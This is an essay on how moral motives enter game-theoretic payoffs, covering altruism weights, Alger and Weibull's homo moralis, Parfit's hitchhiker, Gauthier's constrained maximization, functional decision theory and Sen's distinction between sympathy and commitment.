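Many people cooperate anyway. The economist Ken Binmore says that they must have been playing a different game. In his view the numbers in a game should already include every motive, such as sympathy, guilt or pride in keeping one's word, so if you cooperate, the table above was not a table of your payoffs. Alfano, Rusch and Uhl (2018), in *Ethics, Morality, and Game Theory*, make the same point about experiments in which people knowingly give up money. (Not everybody who cooperates needs different payoffs, however. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, suspects that beginners in the laboratory are following habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people again.)

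Binmore has a stronger version of this standard response, which dissatisfied the commenter on LessWrong. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes his recipe for finding the payoffs of a player called Adam. We first ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had cooperated. If he would defect, we write a larger number for defecting than for cooperating. We then ask what he would do if he knew that she had defected, and fill in the other numbers the same way. If Adam would defect in both cases and is consistent, he will also defect when he doesn't know what Eve has done. In Binmore's view, defecting has the greater utility because Adam would choose it, so it is nonsense to say that he defects because his utility is greater.

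Lehtinen agrees that a person who cooperates can't have had exactly the motives and constraints that the table describes, but he rejects the argument for this conclusion. The players never choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so their choices in the game can't reveal that they prefer the first. Adam also faces a different decision when he knows what Eve has done than when he doesn't. Lehtinen concludes that payoffs represent a player's preferences among outcomes, and that we need a separate principle to get from those preferences to a choice. He finds the principle that people should choose a dominant act compelling.

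The disagreement over what payoffs mean affects how a moral person could cooperate. If payoffs merely summarize choices, nobody can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, so a moral person who cooperates must have different payoffs. If payoffs represent preferences among outcomes, a moral person could also have exactly the payoffs in the table and cooperate by following a different decision rule.

### Caring about the other player

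The simplest way to change the payoffs is to add the other player's money, weighted by *a*, to your own, as Ann did with Ben's interests. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* to you and defecting is worth 5, so you should cooperate when *a* is at least 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so you should cooperate when *a* is at least 1/4.

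It takes less altruism to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because you give up only 1 and the other player gains 4. With a cooperator, you give up 2 and the other player gains 3. The formula doesn't include whether the other player deserves your help.

If both players have a weight above 2/3, cooperating is dominant and the dilemma is gone. If both have a weight below 1/4, they defect as before. Between these limits they face a different game. With a weight of 0.5, your utilities are:

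| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| You defect | 5 | 1.5 |

Now you want to do the opposite of what the other player does. Game theorists call this game chicken, after two drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It has two stable results in which neither player acts at random. In both, one player cooperates and gets no money, while the other defects and gets 5. In a third stable result, each player cooperates with probability 2/3 and earns about 2.56 on average. That is better than the 1 that selfish players get, but the players now have to worry about which of them will take advantage of the other's kindness.

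Moderate altruism can make cooperation harder when people meet repeatedly. Two selfish players can agree to cooperate until somebody defects, and then to defect forever. Cooperating brings 3 in every round, while defecting brings 5 once and 1 after that, so the agreement holds if the chance of another round is always at least 50 percent. If each player puts a weight of 0.2 on the other's money, 37 percent is enough. But Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, show that the agreement fails at every weight between 1/4 and 2/3, however likely the players are to meet again. Altruists with these weights would rather cooperate with a defector than punish them, so nobody believes the threat. A loving parent has the same problem when threatening a punishment that the child knows will never come. Alger and Weibull consider only one form of punishment, and others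 might work better, but their example shows that a little altruism doesn't always make cooperation easier.

### "Suppose everybody behaved like that?"

Caring about the other player isn't the only moral motive to cooperate. Binmore, in *Why all the fuss?* (2015), recalls that his mother was fond of asking what would happen if everybody behaved as he did. He thinks that she was wrong, and that Kant was wrong for the same reason, since one person's choice doesn't make everybody else choose likewise. But you can care about the answer to the question without making that mistake. In a theory that Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, published, an agent wants money and also wants to do whatever would be best if everybody did it. They call such an agent "homo moralis". Let π(*x*, *y*) be the money you get when you do *x* and the other player does *y*. Then the utility function of homo moralis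 is

U = (1 − *k*)·π(*x*, *y*) + *k*·π(*x*, *x*)

The second term is the money you would get if the other player did the same as you, and *k* is the weight you give it. You are selfish if *k* is 0, and you ignore what the other player will actually do if *k* is 1.

If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives you 3 on both terms, for a weighted total of 3, and defecting gives you 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*. So cooperating is at least as good when *k* is at least 1/2. If the other player defects, cooperating gives you 3*k* and defecting gives you 1, so cooperating is at least as good when *k* is at least 1/3.

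| | Weight an altruist needs | Weight homo moralis needs |
|---|---|---|
| To cooperate with a cooperator | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| To cooperate with a defector | 1/4 | 1/3 |

For weights between 1/3 and 1/2, the game is chicken again. The columns differ because the two agents dislike different things about defecting. An altruist who defects on a cooperator dislikes that the other player gets 0 instead of 3. Homo moralis dislikes that he would have got 1 instead of 5 if both players had defected.

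The two agents can differ more than this. Suppose two friends want to meet, and each can go to a good café or a bad one. They each get 2 if they meet at the good café, 1 if they meet at the bad one and 0 if they miss each other. An altruist whose friend is going to the bad café will go there too, however much weight she puts on her friend's payoff, because otherwise they would both get 0. Homo moralis gets 1 from going to the bad café and 2*k* from going to the good one, so he will go to the good one if *k* is above 1/2. Two such agents can't get stuck at the bad café, and Alger and Weibull consider this an advantage of morality over altruism. But if only one of the friends has a *k* above 1/2 and the other goes to the bad café, they will miss each other and both get 0.

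Doing what would be best if everybody did it can also leave others worse off than selfishness would. Alger and Weibull credit an example of this to the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose everybody in a certain country always does A. When two people meet, they earn 0.5 each if both do A and nothing if both do B. If they act differently, the one who does A earns 2 and the one who does B earns 1. A selfish visitor does B, because 1 is more than 0.5, and the native he meets gets 2. A visitor with *k* at 1 does A at random 60 percent of the time, because that would be best if everybody behaved alike. The native she meets gets 1.1 on average.

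Letting players choose at random causes a further difficulty. Suppose *k* is 0.6 and the other player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates. Always defecting is worth 2.6, which is less than the 3 for cooperating. Defecting one time in ten earns a player 3.2 on average, and if both players did it, each would earn 2.89, because they would seldom defect at the same time. The combined score is 0.4 × 3.2 + 0.6 × 2.89, or about 3.01. So homo moralis prefers defecting occasionally to always cooperating, even though he prefers always cooperating to always defecting.

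This mixture scores higher than either of its ingredients, which the independence axiom rules out. Alger and Weibull, in an earlier version of *Homo Moralis* (2012), acknowledge that these preferences generally violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Homo moralis therefore has a function that combines morality with self-interest, but it isn't the kind of utility function that Harsanyi's theorem covers. If players can act at random, the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 no longer apply. When two players have the same *k* and behave alike, they always defect if *k* is at most 1/4, always cooperate if it is at least 2/3, and otherwise cooperate with probability (4*k* − 1)/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 0.5, this probability is 2/3, the same as for two altruists with a weight of 0.5.

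### Where *k* might come from

Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would survive if people with more successful preferences left more descendants or imitators. They derived their formula mathematically from that question, rather than choosing it for its similarity to Kant's ethics.

In their model, members of a very large population meet in pairs. Each person chooses what they like best, but money (or whatever π measures) determines how fast their type spreads. Nobody can see anybody else's preferences. People are somewhat more likely to meet their own type than chance would suggest, perhaps because they deal with relatives or with neighbours who had the same upbringing. Now suppose that everybody does *y*, and a few mutants appear who do *x*. If *σ* is the chance that a mutant meets another mutant while mutants are still very rare, mutants earn an average of

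(1 − *σ*)·π(*x*, *y*) + *σ*·π(*x*, *x*)

This is the utility function of homo moralis with *k* equal to *σ*. Residents with that function already do whatever would be most profitable for a mutant, so no mutant can do better by behaving differently. Suppose everybody cooperates and earns 3. If *σ* is 0.6, mutants who defect earn 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 and die out, but if *σ* is 0.2, they earn 4.2 and spread.

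In the model, *σ* is 1/2 for full siblings who inherit their values from their parents, and 1/4 for half-siblings. For strangers who meet at random it is 0, and selfishness is stable. If a third of graduates go into business with somebody from their own school, and schools teach business values, *σ* is 1/3. Alger and Weibull infer that the same person should be quite moral with her family and quite selfish in an anonymous market. The original formula for the wallet doesn't accommodate this very well, because it had one weight for everything.

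The result assumes that the game is symmetric and that homo moralis has a single best reply to his own behaviour. It establishes his evolutionary stability only against mutants who behave differently from him. *Evolution and Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2016) extends the result from pairs to groups of any finite size. Other economists have found problems with the original version.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, give a counterexample. Two people contribute to a project in which the larger contribution matters more, and *σ* is 1/2. Homo moralis contributes 1.5 and earns 3.75. A mutant who randomly contributes either 1.45 or 1.55 can earn about 3.7512. Akdeniz and colleagues consider this a minor fault that can be repaired by excluding such mutants. Their larger objection is that the theorem covers only cases in which nobody acts at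 random and both players of a type do the same thing. When they drop those restrictions, the original homo moralis can become unstable. Where a stable preference exists among players who may act at random, it leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism with a weight of *σ*.

They also doubt that the theory fits human beings. People often behave morally towards strangers, whom they meet more or less at random. The theory also needs preferences to be hidden, but people are better than other animals at working out what others want. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises a different problem for a related family of models. In these, concern for others is no longer the only stable result once agents can commit themselves to an act without having preferences that would lead them to it.

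Even if the theory were correct, it would explain only why people give morality the weight they do, and would not answer Chang's question of whether they should give it more.

### Moral agents with different causes

So far, adding morality to the payoffs has made people less likely to face a prisoner's dilemma. But the dilemma requires only that two players rank the outcomes in a certain way, whatever their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people who rationally pursue goals of any kind may all achieve less than if they hadn't pursued them rationally.

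Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the usual story about prisoners hides this, because almost every reader feels some sympathy for the other prisoner. To remove that sympathy, he invented a case he called the true prisoner's dilemma. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. The only other party who can help produce the substance is an agent from another dimension that wants it to make paperclips. The agent cares only about paperclips and feels neither pleasure nor pain.

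| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Defecting saves another billion people whatever the other side does, and a good person would want to save them. Giving weight to the other side's payoff doesn't help, since there is no moral reason to care about paperclips. But both sides do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

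Moral agents can also face a dilemma in less exotic situations. Derek Parfit described cases like this one in 1984. Suppose two parents each have some medicine that can give their own child a benefit of 1 or the other parent's child a benefit of 3, and each believes that parents should put their own children first. Whatever the other parent does, each does best for their own child by keeping the medicine, so both children get 1. If both parents gave it away, both children would get 3. The parents may be entirely unselfish, and both do what they think is their duty.

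The agent-relative value that explained why Abe should keep his own promise also makes a prisoner's dilemma possible. Two people who rank outcomes identically can't be in one, because each player must prefer the outcome in which only she defects, and those are different outcomes. Two strict utilitarians therefore never face a prisoner's dilemma, as long as they agree about the facts. It becomes possible again when each person has a special concern for her own children, clients or promises.

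Parfit thought this was a worse problem for morality than for self-interest. A theory of self-interest tells each person how to do well for himself, so it hasn't failed on its own terms if everybody would do better by ignoring it. But people usually expect a morality to be one that a whole community could follow successfully. He proposed revising common-sense morality so that in such cases, parents should do what is best for all the children if enough other people will do the same. The revision would help the parents, who could agree on it, but not in the paperclip case, where the two sides share no morality.

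### The hitchhiker

In another of Parfit's cases, only one person needs to be trustworthy. You are stranded in a desert and will die unless a passing driver takes you to the city. She is selfish but very good at telling from people's faces what they will do. She will take you only if she predicts you will pay her 100 when you arrive. Your survival is worth 10,000 to you.

You would gladly promise to pay. But once you are safe in the city, paying will cost you 100 and bring you nothing, so if you care only about your own interests, you won't do it. The driver can see that you can't be trusted to pay and leaves you to die in the desert, even though you would have been delighted to pay 100 to be rescued.

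The penalty for broken promises that we used for Ann solves the problem. Suppose breaking this promise would lower your utility by 150. In the city, paying lowers your utility by only 100, so you pay. The driver predicts this and rescues you, and you end up with 9,900 instead of nothing. A selfish person in the desert would therefore want to acquire a conscience before the car drove off, if that were possible.

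You might object that a conscience acquired to get a lift isn't much of a conscience, since your reason for having it disappears when you reach the city, and your honesty might disappear too. But it could last, as the fondness of Hooker's prisoner for his cellmates did, and it would have to, because the driver wouldn't be impressed by a conscience that was going to fail on arrival. Most honest people also didn't become honest for personal gain. If something like Alger and Weibull's theory is true, honesty may exist because it benefited our ancestors, but an honest person today doesn't have to value it for that reason, just as hungry people don't have to eat for the sake of their genes.

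In practice, the penalty also has to be the right size and apply to the right acts. If the driver wanted 200, a penalty of 150 would be too small, and she would leave you behind. She would also leave you behind if she judged you only by your face and never asked for a promise, because you would break no promise by walking away without paying. You could add a term for gratitude, but you would need to have it already when you met her, and adding it afterwards would make the function fit the case without explaining anything.

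### Constrained maximization

David Gauthier argued in 1986 that a rational person can keep such promises without any moral preferences. He distinguished two kinds of people, who may have the same preferences. A straightforward maximizer always does what gets him the most, given what others do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as she does better that way than if everybody defected. She defects against everybody else. Gauthier thought self-interest gives people a reason to become constrained maximizers, because other constrained maximizers will then cooperate with them.

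Whether this is true depends on how well people can recognize each other. Suppose two constrained maximizers recognize each other 80 percent of the time and defect otherwise, and a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 20 percent of the time. With the payoffs from the first table, the average results are:

| Share of constrained maximizers in the population | A constrained maximizer earns | A straightforward maximizer earns |
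|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 2.42 | 1.72 |

In the first row, constrained maximizers seldom meet anyone worth cooperating with, and the people who fool them do better. If half the population is constrained, each constrained maximizer needs to be at least two and a half times as likely to recognize a partner as to be fooled by a cheat.

Binmore doesn't believe that people are so easy to read. He calls the assumption the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, says that Darwin had already considered and rejected it, and points out that newspapers are full of successful deceit. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* supports him with a formal result. Players who choose the act they would want everybody to choose have an evolutionary advantage over ordinary maximizers if they can identify whom they are playing against, but otherwise the ordinary maximizers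 win. Gauthier didn't need perfect transparency, though, and 80 percent isn't an absurd figure for close friends or long-standing business partners, although it probably is for two strangers in a laboratory.

The philosophical objection is that a constrained maximizer chooses against her preferences. She cooperates when she could get 5 by defecting, even though by hypothesis she wants the 5 and has no scruples about taking it. On Binmore's definition of payoffs this can't happen, because anyone who cooperates has shown that she prefers to. On Lehtinen's view it is possible, but it still looks irrational.

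Gauthier replied that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit had already given an example that makes this hard to accept. A robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a few minutes. Threats no longer work on him because he doesn't care what happens. It is rational for him to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

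Gauthier later gave a narrower account, on which you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Paying the driver passes this test, because you would have died in the desert if you weren't somebody who pays. Carrying out a threat that has failed to deter anybody doesn't pass, because it leaves you worse off than if you had never made the threat. This deals with some of the worst cases, but a critic can still ask why somebody who is already in the city should care how they would have fared without the plan.

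### Choosing a policy

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have a more radical answer to that question. In their functional decision theory, you ask what would happen if your way of deciding gave one result or another, rather than what the act would cause given everything that has already happened. If the driver predicts you by working out how you decide, her prediction and your later choice depend on the same thing, so in deciding whether to pay you also settle what she predicted. You should therefore follow the best policy, even after you have received its benefits.

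Her predictions don't have to be perfect. Suppose she is right with probability *q*, whether you are going to pay or refuse. If your policy is to pay, you get a lift with probability *q*, so the policy is worth 9,900*q*. If your policy is to refuse, you get a lift only when she is wrong, so the policy is worth 10,000(1 − *q*). Paying is the better policy if *q* is above about 50.3 percent, which is only slightly better than chance.

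If she can't predict at all what you will do, your chance of a lift is the same whichever policy you have, and refusing to pay saves you 100, so the best policy is to break your promise. The table compares two people, one who has a penalty of 150 for breaking promises and chooses each act by its results, and one who has no moral preferences and chooses by policy.

| What the driver is like | The honest person | The policy-chooser |
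|---|---|---|
| Predicts well, asks for a promise of 100 | Gets the lift and pays | Gets the lift and pays |
| Can't predict, asks for a promise of 100 | Pays if she gets a lift | Doesn't pay |
| Predicts well, asks for a promise of 200 | Would not pay, and stays in the desert | Gets the lift and pays |
| Predicts well, asks for no promise but expects 100 | Would not pay, and stays in the desert | Gets the lift and pays |

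The second row suggests that a better decision rule isn't a substitute for morality. Most people would say you owe the money to a driver who trusted you blindly at least as much as to one who had checked, but the policy-chooser pays only the driver who had checked.

The two approaches are harder to tell apart in the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish policy-chooser will cooperate with an exact copy of herself, because the copy will do whatever she does and mutual cooperation gives her 3, while mutual defection gives her 1. She will defect against someone whose thinking is unrelated to hers. If the other player decides just as she does with probability *k*, and otherwise does *y*, her act *x* has an expected value of (1 − *k*)·π(*x*, *y*) + *k*·π(*x*, *x*). This is the formula for homo moralis again, but *k* is now a belief about the other player rather than a moral value. A selfish policy-chooser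 who puts *k* at 0.6 will cooperate with a cooperator, just as a homo moralis with a weight of 0.6 will, if neither of them can act at random. We could distinguish them by telling them that the other player thinks in a completely different way. The policy-chooser's *k* would drop to 0 and she would defect, while the moral agent's weight would stay the same.

A changed decision rule, unlike changed payoffs, can also lead agents to cooperate when neither cares about what the other wants. The humans and the paperclip agent have no values in common, but if each can tell that the other will cooperate only with a cooperator, each has a reason to be that sort of agent. They then save two billion people and make two paperclips. This takes a great deal of insight into an alien mind, and if the humans cooperate because they have misjudged the agent, no one is cured.

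Critics object to this theory, as they do to Gauthier's, that paying the driver seems perverse once you are in the city. You have 100 in your pocket and would rather keep it, the driver can't take you back to the desert, and you made no promise that you care about. The objection gets stronger as the price rises. If your life is worth 10,000 to you, a driver who predicts perfectly could ask for 9,000, and the policy-chooser would pay it.

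Defenders answer that people who reason like the critics die in the desert, and that a theory of rational choice should not leave people predictably worse off by their own standards. The critics reply that the driver rewards irrationality, which is bad luck for rational travellers, and that punishing people for following a theory doesn't show that the theory is wrong. Both sides agree about what happens to each kind of traveller, but they disagree about whether rationality belongs to single acts or to whole ways of deciding. Payoffs can't settle that disagreement, because they are the same on either view.

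A person can change both her payoffs and her decision rule. Suppose a traveller chooses by policy and also has a penalty of 150 for breaking promises. She would pay 100 to the driver who can't predict her choice, because breaking her promise would be worse for her than paying. She would also pay 200 to the driver who can predict it, because she chooses by policy. The penalty alone would not have got her into that driver's car, since it is less than 200.

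## What the combined function says about a person's welfare

When the honest hitchhiker reaches the city and pays the driver, her utility falls by 100. If she broke her promise, it would fall by 150. Paying therefore gives her 50 more utility than walking away, but it may not make her 50 better off. If the 150 stands for the shame she would feel, perhaps it does. If it stands for how strongly she objects to cheating, and she would soon have felt fine, then paying leaves her 100 poorer with no benefit to her in return. Her choices and her combined function are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether paying makes her better off.

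### One ordering with four uses

Economists have often ignored this difference. In the best-known criticism, *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) complained that they give each person a single preference ordering and take it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarize what she thinks should be done, and describe what she actually chooses. Sen wrote that somebody with no use for these distinctions could be perfectly consistent but "must be a bit of a fool".

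The habit of treating utility as welfare comes partly from defining preference as choice, so that anyone who chooses consistently maximizes their own utility. Sen calls this approach definitional egoism and points out that it holds for "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". The approach is harmless unless someone concludes that all three are doing what is best for themselves.

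The definition is based on the idea that we can find out what people prefer only by watching what they choose. Sen had also met this idea outside economics, in an English literature examination at Calcutta University where he had to compare the characters of Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say which of them he would choose.

The habit also has an older source in Edgeworth, who made self-interest the first principle of economics. But he thought the typical man of his century was "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". He assumed pure egoism only for war and trade, where he expected moral considerations to have little force.

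### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about other people. If knowing that somebody tortures prisoners makes you ill, you feel sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. In a combined function, commitment belongs in the moral term, while sympathy changes the self-interest term because other people's fortunes affect how well your own life goes.

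Sen says that acting on sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, because other people's pleasure pleases you and their pain pains you. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, thinks readers have oversimplified this. Sympathy can be just a feeling, as when a doctor cures Ben and Ann is glad, though she did nothing to help. If Ann does help Ben, she might do it to feel better, or she might want only to help him and feel better as a side effect. Sen counts both as sympathy, but her own welfare is her goal only in the first case.

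Under Sen's narrow definition, a person acts from commitment when she chooses an act that she believes will give her less welfare than another act available to her. If she is unsure of the results, we compare expected welfare. This definition leaves out people who do their duty when it also happens to benefit them, so Sen suggests a broader one, in which an act can also show commitment if the person would still have done it had it not been best for her.

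Suppose the finder of the wallet would gain 400 by keeping it but suffer remorse worth 500. Returning it is then in his interest. By the broader definition, he may still be acting from commitment if he would return it even after a visit to Zuboff's hypnotist. Sen admits that this is hard to establish, even about yourself, because people don't always know what they would do in different circumstances. Peacock concludes that commitment differs from sympathy in the person's reason for acting, whatever welfare she expects.

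In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair, so the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. Sen observes that the first boy would have lost nothing if he would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. His anger suggests that his motive would have been commitment.

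Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story shows this, as Peacock later explains. The boy may just be following a rule of good manners, as Sen's cake-eater does, and be cross that the other boy isn't. But if following the rule means giving up an apple he would have enjoyed more, his choice still isn't a guide to his welfare.

Sen's other example is from Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*. Richard Dudgeon is ready to be hanged in place of another man. The man's wife, Judith Anderson, thinks Dudgeon is acting out of pity for her husband or love for her. Dudgeon denies both. He says that he had no motive and no interest, but that he couldn't take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's in.

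Sen thinks commitment matters in economics as well as in matters of life and death. Economists have designed schemes to make people reveal truthfully how much a road or a park is worth to them, on the assumption that people otherwise give whatever answer benefits them most. Sen doubts this, because few conversations go the way they would if people were that self-interested. He imagines a stranger who asks the way to the railway station. The other person points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way, and the stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope in case it contains something valuable. Sen also thinks no employer could supervise everybody closely enough to make hard work serve each worker's own interest, so every economy depends partly on people's attitudes to their jobs.

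### Ranking the rankings

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) had already given each person two sets of preferences. A person's ethical preferences are the ones she would have if she considered everybody impartially, and her subjective preferences are the ones she actually has. Suppose a new tax would cost Ann 10 and give 2 to each of nine neighbours. If she imagines having an equal chance of being any of the ten people, her expected gain is (18 − 10)/10 = 0.8, so she ethically prefers the tax. But if she cares little about her neighbours, she subjectively prefers to keep her money.

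According to *Amartya Sen's commitments*, a blog post about the essay, Sen considered this an advance. But he complained that it gives no basis for choosing between the two orderings when they conflict, as they do when Ann has to vote on the tax. Harsanyi's defenders could answer that Ann's subjective preferences always take priority, because they are the ones she actually has. But then they already include whatever weight she gives to ethics, which leaves us with a single combined ordering again.

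Two orderings may also be too few. Sen notes that the claims of families, friends, neighbourhoods and social classes lie between those of oneself and those of everybody. For example, a worker who joins a strike to support her colleagues is neither selfish nor impartial.

He proposed that we rank the orderings themselves. Suppose Ann can use her concert ticket, give it to her friend Ben, who would return the favour some day, or give it to Cath, a lonely neighbour whom she doesn't much like.

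| What the ordering represents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's interests, leaving out sympathy | Use it | Ben | Cath |
| Ann's welfare, including her pleasure at Ben's delight | Ben | Use it | Cath |
| What Ann thinks she should do | Cath | Ben | Use it |
| What Ann would choose | Ben | Cath | Use it |

A utility function fitted to Ann's choices represents only the last row. If we watch her give the ticket to Ben, we can't tell whether she did it for his sake or for the pleasure of seeing him happy. We learn more if Ben is away, because she then gives the ticket to Cath instead of going to the concert herself, although giving it to Cath is the worst option for her.

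Ann might think the third ordering is the best to live by, followed by the fourth, the second and then the first. Somebody else could make exactly the same choices as Ann but think the fourth ordering, which they both follow, is already ideal. Only Ann wants to change, but the same function represents both people's choices. Sen thought we need rankings of rankings to express moral judgements like Ann's.

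*Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of a person who wishes she liked vegetarian food more. She may order the vegetarian dish, even though she would enjoy the lamb, because she wants to be someone who chooses vegetarian food. A single function can represent this wish if the outcomes include her tastes. Suppose eating lentils and loving them scores 10, eating lamb and loving it scores 8, and eating lentils while longing for lamb scores 5. With her present tastes she orders the lamb, because 8 is more than 5, but she would acquire a taste for lentils if she could, because 10 is more than 8. The scores don't show whether she objects to killing animals or is worried about her heart, whereas Sen's proposal keeps track of which ordering is the moral one.

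The ranking of rankings does less to answer his own complaint about Harsanyi. If Ann admires the third ordering but acts on the fourth, we can't infer from her ranking of the orderings that she will give Ben the ticket. We still have to know how much her ideals influence her, which is again the question of the weight.

### Self-sacrifice

Suppose that going to the gallows has a self-interest value of −1,000 for Dudgeon, and that letting another man hang in his place has a weighted moral value of −1,200. His utility is then −1,000 if he goes and −1,200 if he saves himself. If utility measured welfare, he would be 200 better off going to the gallows than saving himself.

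The same thing happens whenever somebody willingly gives something up. Mark Overvold made this objection in 1980 to theories that define a person's interest as what she most wants to do, all things considered. Someone normally counts as sacrificing herself if she acts voluntarily, expects to lose by it, and had a better option for herself. But if the best act for her is by definition the one she most wants to do, no voluntary act can meet all three conditions. She can still harm herself through ignorance, but she can't knowingly harm herself for somebody else's sake. Bricker's definition of a prudent person, as one who acts to get what he wants, has the same consequence.

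We can avoid the problem by measuring sacrifice with the self-interest term alone, where Dudgeon loses 1,000, but we can't tell from his choices what is in that term. Another man with the same function might go to the gallows because surviving would make him so miserable that his life would be 200 worse than no life at all. For him the whole −1,200 is self-interest, so he sacrifices nothing. This is why Sen held that evidence of commitment must include introspection and discussion, not just observed choices.

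Overvold suggested that a person's self-interest includes only those desires that couldn't be satisfied unless she existed. Your desire to be healthy counts, because you can't be healthy without existing, but your desire that strangers not starve doesn't, because they could eat in a world without you. This works for many cases but fails for agent-relative values. Abe's desire that Abe keep his promise requires Abe, so it would count as part of his self-interest even if keeping the promise brought him only trouble. Dudgeon's refusal to put another man's neck in the noose would count too, because it is about what he himself does.

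### Is a commitment a preference?

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, divide Sen's argument into three steps: commitments are an important part of human behaviour, the usual theory of rational choice can't accommodate them, and so we need a better theory. The philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts the first step and rejects the second. He thinks we should use "preference" only for a person's ranking of options after she has taken everything into account. Commitments are among the things she takes into account, so they help form her preferences and can't conflict with them. In the ticket example, only Ann's fourth ordering would be a preference, and the other three would describe considerations that influence it.

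On Hausman's view, Dudgeon prefers to go to the gallows even though it makes him worse off, so self-sacrifice is not a puzzle. But this view makes it harder for economists to infer welfare from choices. Hausman thinks that preferences are at best evidence of what is good for people, and good evidence only when people are looking after their own interests and know enough about their options. This seems right, and it resolves much of Sen's disagreement with the theory of choice, but not his complaint about the four uses.

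Broome's doubt that utility measures welfare, even for people who care only about welfare, also bears on Harsanyi's theorem. Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up people's utilities without connecting them to well-being. The philosopher Hilary Greaves replies that "well-being" never had a precise quantitative meaning, so we shouldn't assume there is an independent quantity for the utilities to match. Her reply may settle which scale to use for a person's own good, but it doesn't help with a combined function, because changing the scale doesn't make Abe's duty a benefit to him.

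Sen later made a stronger claim that Hausman's definition doesn't obviously cover. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) held that a person can reasonably follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of her own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. In one of his examples, a passenger is enjoying the sun in a window seat when his neighbour asks him to pull down the blind so that the neighbour can play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a waste of time and doesn't want to encourage it, but he does as he is asked.

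The philosopher Philip Pettit finds it hard to understand how the passenger could be acting on a goal that isn't his own, since to act at all is normally to pursue some goal that you have. In *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005), he argues that the most plausible explanation for Sen's claim is that Sen thinks of people's goals too narrowly, as a standing system that they bring to every decision. On Pettit's account, what Sen describes as going beyond your own goals is forming a new one, perhaps just for the occasion, that puts somebody else's good first, so the passenger now has the goal of letting his neighbour play.

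Hans Bernhard Schmid's *Beyond Self-Goal Choice* (2009) defends Sen's claim that people can act on goals other than their own, arguing that it makes sense for goals people share. On his view, committed people are basically team players. A viola player may practise a dull part because the orchestra wants to play the symphony well, and that goal is the orchestra's rather than hers. This account fits musicians better than it fits two strangers on a plane with no shared project.

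Pettit's explanation keeps the passenger within the theory of choice but makes it hard to predict what he will do. If he can form a new goal whenever somebody asks him for something, we can add the goal to his utility function only after he has acted on it. As with Isaac's tippers, a more general taste would be more useful, in this case for granting reasonable requests. The passenger could instead treat the request as a limit on what he may do with the blind, which is how the economist Matthew Rabin models some moral rules.

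### Counting the same concern twice

Governments and charities often want to know how much good a policy would do altogether. If they add up people's combined functions, they can get the wrong answer even when every function is accurate.

Suppose a policy can give 10 units of welfare to B or 12 to C. A gets nothing from either, but she puts a weight of 0.5 on B's welfare.

| | Help B | Help C |
|---|---|---|
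| B's gain | 10 | 0 |
| C's gain | 0 | 12 |
| A's concern for B | 5 | 0 |
| Sum of everybody's preferences | 15 | 12 |

Although C would gain more, the sum favours B because B's 10 units count as 10 in B's own function and as another 5 in A's. Harsanyi's theorem does not prevent this double counting, because the sum includes whatever preferences the citizens have, provided they satisfy the axioms.

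The error grows as more people care about B. If four people care about him as A does, his 10 units count as 30, and the friendless C would have to gain more than 30 to outweigh them. Two people who each wish B ill with a weight of −0.5 would cancel his 10 units, so a policy that helped him would seem to do no good. If A and B each care about the other's whole utility with a weight of 0.5, as in the loop between Ann and Ben, A's utility rises by 6.7 and B's by 13.3, so the 10 units count as 20.

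Whether 15 is too high for the original case depends on the kind of concern A has. If it is sympathy, and seeing B do well makes her life 5 units better, then helping B produces 15 units of welfare and is the better policy. If it is commitment, A gains nothing, and helping B produces only 10. If her pleasure is worth 2 and the remaining 3 is commitment, the policies tie at 12. So we need Sen's distinction to add up welfare correctly, and we can't tell from A's function which case is hers.

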